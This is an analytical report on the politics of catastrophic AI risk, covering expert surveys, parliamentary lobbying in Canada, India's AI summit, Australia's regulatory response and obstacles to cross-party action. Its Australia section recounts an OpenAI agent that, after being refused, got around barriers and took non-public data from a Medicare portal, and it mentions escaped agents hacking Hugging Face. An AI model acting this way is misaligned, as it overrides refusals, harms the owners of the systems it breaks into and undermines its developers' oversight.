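The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, has surveyed experts about global dangers for roughly two decades. Its respondents come from business, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society. Only some of them influence policy directly, so this survey is a looser measure of elite opinion than the survey of American security officials.

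Respondents score how severe more than 30 risks are likely to be over the next two years and the next ten, and the Forum ranks the risks by average score. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" has been a separate item since the 2024 edition. Earlier editions combined AI with other new technologies, such as biotechnology, so their rankings cannot be compared with later ones.

| Edition | Date of survey | Respondents | Rank of AI over two years | Rank of AI over ten years |
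|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | September–October 2023 | about 1,500 | 29th of 34 | 6th |
| 2025 | September–October 2024 | about 900 | 31st of 33 | 6th |
| 2026 | August–September 2025 | about 1,300 | 30th of 33 | 5th |

The gap between the two columns is very large and hardly changed while AI models improved a great deal. Respondents consistently thought AI would do serious harm, but not soon. The Argument's analysts explained American voters' priorities in much the same way.

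The item is also much broader than catastrophic risk. The Forum defines it as negative consequences of AI for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies, which would include mass unemployment. But some worry about AI falls under other headings, such as misinformation, which AI makes cheaper to produce. Misinformation ranked first in the two-year outlook in both the 2024 and 2025 editions.

The rankings also measure severity, not priority. The latest respondents answered nearly a year before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They placed AI near the bottom of the list for the two years to the second half of 2027, a period in which governments would soon be investigating escaped agents.

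### Canada: one advocate and a third of Parliament

ControlAI, which had won over British parliamentarians through individual briefings, assigned one staff member to do the same in Canada. The staff member, who writes as Ishual and used to work on AI safety in Yoshua Bengio's research group, held a first meeting in July 2025. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, counted more than 135 lawmakers briefed by late November 2026, including over 100 members of the House of Commons and over 20 senators. The two houses have about 428 sitting members, so Ishual had spoken for at least half an hour with nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament.

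By March 2026 Parliament had held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), wrote that the group's work had led to them. That is an interested party's claim, though the witness list makes it believable, since Miotti and the Canadian advocate both testified. So did:

- Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture
- Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work
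- Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute
- David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal

All of these witnesses are among the more alarmed people in the field. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *‘State of emergency’* that when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that September, Krueger thought it would not be enough to avoid disaster. Miotti's list is incomplete, so it doesn't show how much the committee heard from people who think extinction unlikely. The hearings also don't show whether the committee's members agreed with the witnesses.

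More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's Canadian statement. That is about 9% of Parliament, compared with about 7% of the two Houses at Westminster in May. But the briefings seem to have persuaded a smaller share of those who received them in Canada than in Britain. Even if every Canadian supporter had been briefed, only about 30% of the 135 parliamentarians briefed there had signed, while nearly half did in Britain. The Canadian statement had been public only since June, so some may still be deciding.

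The supporters signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit any party. This is especially true of senators, most of whom sit outside the national parties' caucuses. To take a position on superintelligence, a Canadian party would have to put the subject in its platform or vote together on a bill.

The Canadian government had been moving away from regulation. Its main AI bill, which would have set rules for "high-impact" systems, lapsed when Parliament was suspended in January 2025. Mark Carney became prime minister that March and later appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first minister for AI. In June 2025 Solomon said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on the economic benefits. But Canada kept the AI safety institute it had founded in November 2024.

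Solomon still sounded calm in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's warning. The minister said that the government was following the matter closely and that solutions existed, according to The Canadian Press's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). He thus acknowledged a problem without adopting the ban the campaign wants.

Canada should have been receptive to the campaign. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most famous scientists to warn about extinction, both live there, and 85% of Canadians in a Leger poll of August 2025 wanted governments to regulate AI. One advocate's 16 months of work there is impressive and has drawn attention, but it has not yet led to policy.

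### India: development and access first

India hosted the fourth of the summits that began at Bletchley Park, which opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. India called it the AI Impact Summit, leaving "safety" out of the title as France had before it. The hosts organised it around "people, planet and progress". One of the seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others covered skills, social inclusion, science, economic growth, efficient and resilient AI, and access to computing power and data.

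Almost 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, including China, the United States and Britain. The United States and Britain had refused to sign in Paris. The declaration proposed a voluntary charter for spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy. Agreement was fairly easy because the declaration imposed no duties. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

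The change is clearer in the companies' promises. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. In New Delhi, leading companies promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Such testing can find serious problems, such as bad medical advice in Tamil, but governments cannot use it to assess the risk of loss of control.

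The new priorities matched India's domestic policy. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, but recommend no new law and say innovation should normally come before restraint.

People who see catastrophic AI risk as a rich countries' priority point first to urgent needs. Tuberculosis kills about 300,000 Indians a year, and software that reads chest X-rays can find cases in districts without a radiologist. They argue that a government that delayed such tools would be letting identifiable patients die to guard against a speculative danger.

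The strength of this argument depends on the size of the danger. A one-in-500 chance of human extinction over ten years amounts to about 2.9 million expected deaths in India (1.45 billion ÷ 500), roughly as many as tuberculosis would kill there in that time. Many researchers who worry about extinction put the chance far higher, while many sceptics put it lower. But India faces a trade-off between the two dangers only if reducing one makes the other worse. Software that reads X-rays for clinics doesn't require superintelligence, so rules for a handful of frontier developers need not delay it. A general slowdown would hurt India more, because Indian companies build products on foreign models and would have to wait for better ones.

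A second argument is that safety rules could be unfair, because the countries that lead in AI could write them to keep everyone else behind. India has refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for much the same reason, since the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Amodei's wish to preserve the democracies' lead does little to ease this suspicion. The concern about fairness is a good reason for India to demand a share in writing the rules, but it doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous.

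A catastrophe would also harm poor people, and an engineered virus would probably kill a larger share of people where hospitals are scarce. India also has no frontier AI company, so it has no direct control over the models that might cause the harm. This gives it more reason than the United States to want international rules.

Indian opinion does not fit the argument well. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Indians modestly preferred safety to innovation, and they preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference between international and national rules. Indians' support for regulating AI was high, though lower than in most of the other countries. These results don't measure fear of extinction, but they mean an Indian government could take up the issue without defying its voters.

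### Australia: an AI agent in the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to Parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. It read some internal files and took both public and non-public statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

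Nobody had told the agent to attack anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it was "told no" and found a way around some of the barriers. This was literally a loss of control, but a small one that did little harm, and people could still switch the agent off.

OpenAI's staff reviewed billions of past runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company emailed an inbox for tips from the public 29 days later. Officials first read the email about 36 hours after it was sent, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

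Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach at the United Nations in late September. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Pearlman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that the story dominated Australian headlines, partly because Medicare is among the country's most prized institutions. Albanese complained to Sam Altman in person and set up a task force. On 21 September Australia had also joined more than 20 countries in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, and Pearlman reports that the government used the breach to justify its support.

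The domestic response came on 10 November. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that Albanese would create a regulator to enforce mandatory standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to manage serious risks throughout development and quickly report incidents such as "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Companies that broke the rules would face fines, but the government has not said how large.

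Ministers also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Criminal law usually requires proof that a person meant to do wrong, and in this case there may have been no such person. Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would instead have to show that a company developed a model that caused harm and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

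These plans address loss of control more directly than anything the British government has promised. They apply to development as well as use, so they could cover an internal agent like this one. Faster reporting could have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI waited, but not the weeks in which the company apparently did not know what its agent had done.

The Medicare breach is a good test of whether a local incident makes AI risk more salient, because it was concrete and involved an institution that nearly every voter uses. It clearly made the risk more salient to the government. In December 2025 the government had dropped an earlier plan for mandatory "guardrails" and chosen to rely mostly on existing laws, but less than two months after disclosing the breach, it promised a regulator with powers to punish.

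The new rules had other causes besides the breach. The government had created an Office of AI in July to oversee national standards, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that ministers were planning new rules before they knew about the breach. The Hugging Face hack and the companies' own calls for a slowdown came in the same months. Australia was also unusually willing to regulate technology companies, having banned children under 16 from holding social media accounts the previous December. The breach probably made the rules stricter, sped up their introduction, and gave ministers an example that voters could understand.

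The breach did not turn the Australian government against AI. Albanese told the United Nations that "we can't ignore AI or prevent it", and continued to court investment from the same companies. Ministers treated the breach mainly as a failure of cybersecurity and disclosure, which did not require them to decide whether a more capable agent might one day be impossible to stop.

The effect on voters is much less certain. In June, before anyone in Australia knew of the breach, the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, found that 64% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Australians had already ranked near the top for worry about AI in earlier Ipsos and Pew surveys, so their worry had less room to grow than the priority they gave the issue. Only a survey question about that priority, asked both before and after September, could show whether it rose.

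## What keeps parties from acting together

Australia's government promised binding rules soon after the Medicare breach. Britain and the United States still had no cross-party plan for a national law against AI catastrophe, although politicians from rival parties had warned of the danger for several years. The likely obstacles are the small electoral reward, disagreement among experts, the way campaigners describe the danger, competition with China, and distrust of the people giving the warnings.

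### A worry that wins few votes

Even polls that let people name several issues have found that few prioritize AI. According to *What the public really thinks about AI*, AP-NORC asked Americans in December 2025 to name five problems for the government to work on in 2026, and 3% mentioned technology, AI or social media. In a Navigator survey, 7% of voters put AI among their top five issues. Both polls came before the events of summer 2026, but very few people said AI had decided their vote that November, so there is strong evidence that the electoral reward is small.

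Parties may still cooperate on AI risk when doing so wins them few votes. When an issue is a low priority for voters, a government can drop it with little political risk, as Labour did with its promised law. But few voters will punish an MP for signing a statement on it alongside political opponents. ControlAI won supporters from eight parties in the Commons despite the issue's low priority, and the EU's rules on loss of control took effect without much public demand.

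Low salience probably gives organised interests more influence. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology entrepreneur, argues that money decides political fights that get little public attention, while votes decide the prominent ones. It relies partly on a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. But prominent issues can stall too. On gun control, which the essay also discusses, years of public pressure have produced little federal law because the parties had already taken opposite sides.

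### What AI researchers worry about most

Politicians who want to wait can point to disagreement among experts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reported that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their chief worry. In June 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and about 7.6% started the survey. Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team gave each answer up to three labels.

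| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Even the most common worry reached only 10.6%, so 3.4% is less remarkable than it sounds. The team also counted fears about controlling AI separately from existential risk. The last four rows add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though the true total is lower if some answers had more than one of these labels. Karanam wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because of this larger group. Karanam, who labelled most of the answers, still concluded that such fears were a small share of the worries.

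People's chief worry does not show how likely they think other dangers are. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treated researchers as forecasters and that its organisers focus on existential risk. These objections are a good reason not to take the 5% too literally, but they do not show that researchers think the risk is negligible.

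Part of the disagreement is about whether artificial general intelligence is coming at all. In the 2024 survey, 51% thought it inevitable and 24% did not, and 5% of the first group worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the second. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the danger may make people worry, or people who find it far-fetched may not bother to learn about it.

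Definitions of catastrophe also differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, but they could count a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic even if nobody died.

Disagreement among AI researchers gives politicians an excuse to wait, but there is little sign that it divides them by party, since about as many Republicans as Democrats in Congress take artificial general intelligence seriously. It also did not stop 28 countries from signing the Bletchley Declaration. A consensus among researchers might not unite the American parties either, since they split over climate change even though climate scientists largely agreed.

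### Extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk to voters about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does not work, because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The paper proposes campaigning on harms that voters already recognise and using the pressure to win rules that also guard against catastrophe. For example, public anger about teenagers who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots might lead to compulsory safety testing, and the same testers could later look for signs that a model was escaping control.

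In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took part in a test of 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

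A British experiment gave a similar result for extinction. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the group's index, jobs 58 and extinction 14, the lowest score. Jobs did much worse than in the American test, so campaigners cannot assume that the same message will work everywhere.

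These tests compare messages with one another, so even the weakest message may persuade some people. In a small pilot study by Wilson, participants read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes, and 79% said they had become more concerned. But people are poor judges of how much their views have changed, and some may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

The history of nuclear weapons is a better objection, because fear of nuclear war led millions of people to protest in the early 1980s. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, campaigners against catastrophic AI risk mainly lacked a real example when the message test took place, nine months before OpenAI's agents provided one.

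By luck, the American research firm Engagious was testing messages on either side of that change. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In such tests participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, they supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

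- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

The first script also cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

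For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and wrote that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering. But the firm had made other changes to the script, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the hack may not explain the whole effect. Engagious gave no scores or group sizes and did not name the sponsor of either round. The sponsor probably favoured regulation, because the plan was to raise concern and then "pivot to the need for regulation".

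The result on the six policies is encouraging for cross-party cooperation, since it suggests that politicians could agree on testing without agreeing about extinction.

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. People who read headlines about existential risk rated AI's capacity to cause catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who read no headlines. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. They rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, but this drop did not recur in the larger third experiment.

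A campaign can therefore probably mention extinction alongside present harms without losing its audience's interest in present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction might still affect what governments fund and regulate, which an experiment on individuals cannot measure.

The most doubtful step in Trippenbach and colleagues' argument is that rules on everyday harms will grow into protection against catastrophe. They admit that a campaign might achieve only age limits for chatbots. The American midterms were discouraging, because anger about data centres mostly led to proposals about electricity bills.

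Everyday harms from AI can also be partisan issues. Greg Casar, who co-wrote the bill to ban superintelligence, was also building a Democratic message about AI and jobs, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. In the October 2025 message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while those about child safety appealed more evenly to both parties. A campaign about jobs might draw more attention to AI but make agreement between the parties harder.

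Framing was much less of an obstacle in Westminster, where nearly half of the uncommitted politicians who met ControlAI signed its statement after hearing about the risk of extinction. A half-hour meeting leaves time to answer objections, unlike a petition or advertisement. Voters need a simpler message, and most of the evidence suggests it should not start with extinction.

### The race with China

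Competition with China matters most in the United States, where it gives both parties a reason to oppose restraints on AI. Members of Congress who mainly fear losing to China, such as the Republican Nancy Mace and the Democrat Elissa Slotkin, can agree more easily on export controls, which slow China, than on limits that would slow American companies.

Climate policy offers a precedent. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would limit American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, including China. Senators who wanted action on climate change voted with those who did not. Countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December, and the United States never ratified it.

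American voters seem less committed than their leaders to the AI race with China. Fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll of autumn 2026 thought it very important to compete with China. In a Politico poll in May 2026, only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. Some conservative men in Engagious's focus groups feared that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Focus groups cannot show how common this view is, but these suggest that some conservatives object to America acting alone and would accept limits that also applied to China.

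The obstacle is weaker in countries that do not expect to win the AI race. Fear of losing investment or depending on American technology can also lead these countries to weaken regulation, but the EU still enforced its rules and Australia still announced new ones.

### Distrust of the messengers

Companies that warn about AI also profit from it and pay for election campaigns. In 2024 a writer for Flux asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that warning about a hypothetical danger costs a company less than fixing present harms. Others suspect that talk of extinction makes a product seem powerful and attracts investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT's success brought in the investment, and the rapid development then made more people worry.

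Many of the people who warn about AI are outside the Republican coalition, which gives Republicans another reason for distrust. In *The devil you know*, Leicht thinks this explains why David Sacks attacks safety advocates so fiercely. If Sacks dismissed fears about jobs and mental health in the same way, he would come into conflict with powerful Republicans who share those fears.

Conservative messengers might therefore do better. In May 2026 the conservative campaign group Humans First published a letter from more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. But the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists, members of a movement that has long worried about AI, had helped start the group. This led some of Trump's allies to suspect that it was "astroturf",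 a campaign that only appears to be grassroots.

The economist Abel Brodeur found in an experiment that negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. Unlike Musk or Altman, neither messenger was selling AI or had an obvious party affiliation, so this result does not conflict with the dial tests. Together, the results suggest that a messenger's interests matter more than their professional expertise.

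Distrust of AI companies gives people less reason to believe the companies' warnings, but this was a smaller obstacle in Britain, where the prime minister could quote the government's own AI Security Institute. He gave his warning even though the industry had far greater access to ministers. Distrust also gives people more reason to want the companies controlled, and it may even have helped regulation in Australia, where OpenAI's slow report of the Medicare breach strengthened the case for making companies report such incidents.

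### Elite cues and partisan sorting

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller set out the standard account of how elite cues shape public opinion. When leaders of both parties say roughly the same thing, their supporters tend to agree. When the leaders disagree, the supporters who follow politics most closely hear about it first and their opinions diverge. Other supporters may follow later.

Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, compares two explanations for partisan division over AI. In the elite-driven account, party leaders take new positions and voters adopt them. In the other, voters already have fairly consistent views and move to the party that shares them once the leaders' positions are clear. A few prominent politicians giving the same message could prevent the division if leaders cause it, but would only delay it if voters already disagree.

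Some American evidence fits the elite-driven account. According to Tech Brew (2025), Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023. By June 2025, after Trump returned to office and embraced AI, the gap had closed. Overall concern had barely changed since August 2023, so Republicans must have become calmer while Democrats became more worried. The Washington Times (2026) also reported that the parties had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024 but very different ones by May 2026.

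But Republicans did not follow Trump on everything. Conservatives were about as afraid of extinction from AI in 2026 as in 2023, and most Trump voters still wanted some federal rules or principles for AI. A June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, quoted in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, found "negligible" differences between the parties. Trump may have made Republicans like the AI industry more without persuading them that it should go unregulated.

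Some gaps between the parties also come from differences between their supporters rather than from their leaders. *The Politics of AI* found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, but that differences in education accounted for most of the gap. Similar differences might explain part of the partisan gap in fears about AI.

### What happened to agreement on climate change

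American politicians once agreed on climate change much as many now agree on AI. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". The Senate approved the United Nations climate convention in 1992 without serious opposition. In the late 1990s Democratic and Republican voters were about equally likely to think that global warming had begun, but by 2008 they differed by more than 30 percentage points.

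Both parties supported the 1992 climate convention partly because it required little of anyone. They moved apart as proposals became costly, especially for coal and oil producers, many of them in Republican states. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who studied decades of American news coverage, found that Republicans had also become more sceptical partly in reaction to Democratic politicians who spoke about the climate. Similarly, Democrats who campaign loudly against superintelligence could drive Republicans away from the cause even if Republican leaders say nothing.

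Agreement lasted much longer in Britain. The Commons passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 by 463 votes to 3, after the Conservatives and Labour had competed to look greener. The Conservatives did not promise to repeal the Act until October 2025. The Act had set up an independent committee and a series of legal limits on emissions, and governments of both parties had used them for 17 years.

AI may be less likely to divide the parties because the direct costs of frontier rules would fall on a few companies that fund politicians in both parties. But data centres spread the industry's money more widely, and Trump has already made rapid AI development part of his programme. The existing agreement on AI safety has also not been tested much, since most of the politicians who support it have signed a statement or sponsored a bill without having to impose a large cost on anyone.

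### Whether one party has to own the issue

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* warns that once AI safety becomes one party's cause, the other will turn against it. American climate policy gives this fear some support. Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 without any Republican votes, and a Republican Congress repealed many of them in 2025. AI companies would have little reason to change their plans for a safety law they expected the next government to repeal.

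The opposing view is that politicians rarely spend time and money on a cause unless their party will get the credit. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act without Republican votes in 2010, and it survived a Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017. California and New York, where Democrats control the legislature, have laws on catastrophic AI risk, while every bipartisan plan in Congress has stalled. But the health law survived partly because it gave millions of people insurance they did not want to lose. An AI safety law would have fewer such defenders, because nobody could point to a catastrophe it had prevented.

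The better strategy depends partly on how a country makes its laws. In Britain, Labour has enough MPs to pass an AI law alone, but it lacks a prime minister willing to introduce one. Support from a few Conservatives would help the law last. In the United States, overriding Trump's veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A treaty with China would also need two-thirds of the Senate, whoever was president. Party ownership of the issue could help Democrats prepare a law for 2029, but anyone who expects a catastrophe before then needs Republican votes.

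The parties could also compete to be the one voters trust most on the issue, as the British parties did on climate change before 2008. Something similar began in 2026, when candidates of both parties became more sceptical of data centres. This kind of competition needs voters who will reward the winner, and very few voters would still do so on catastrophic risk alone.
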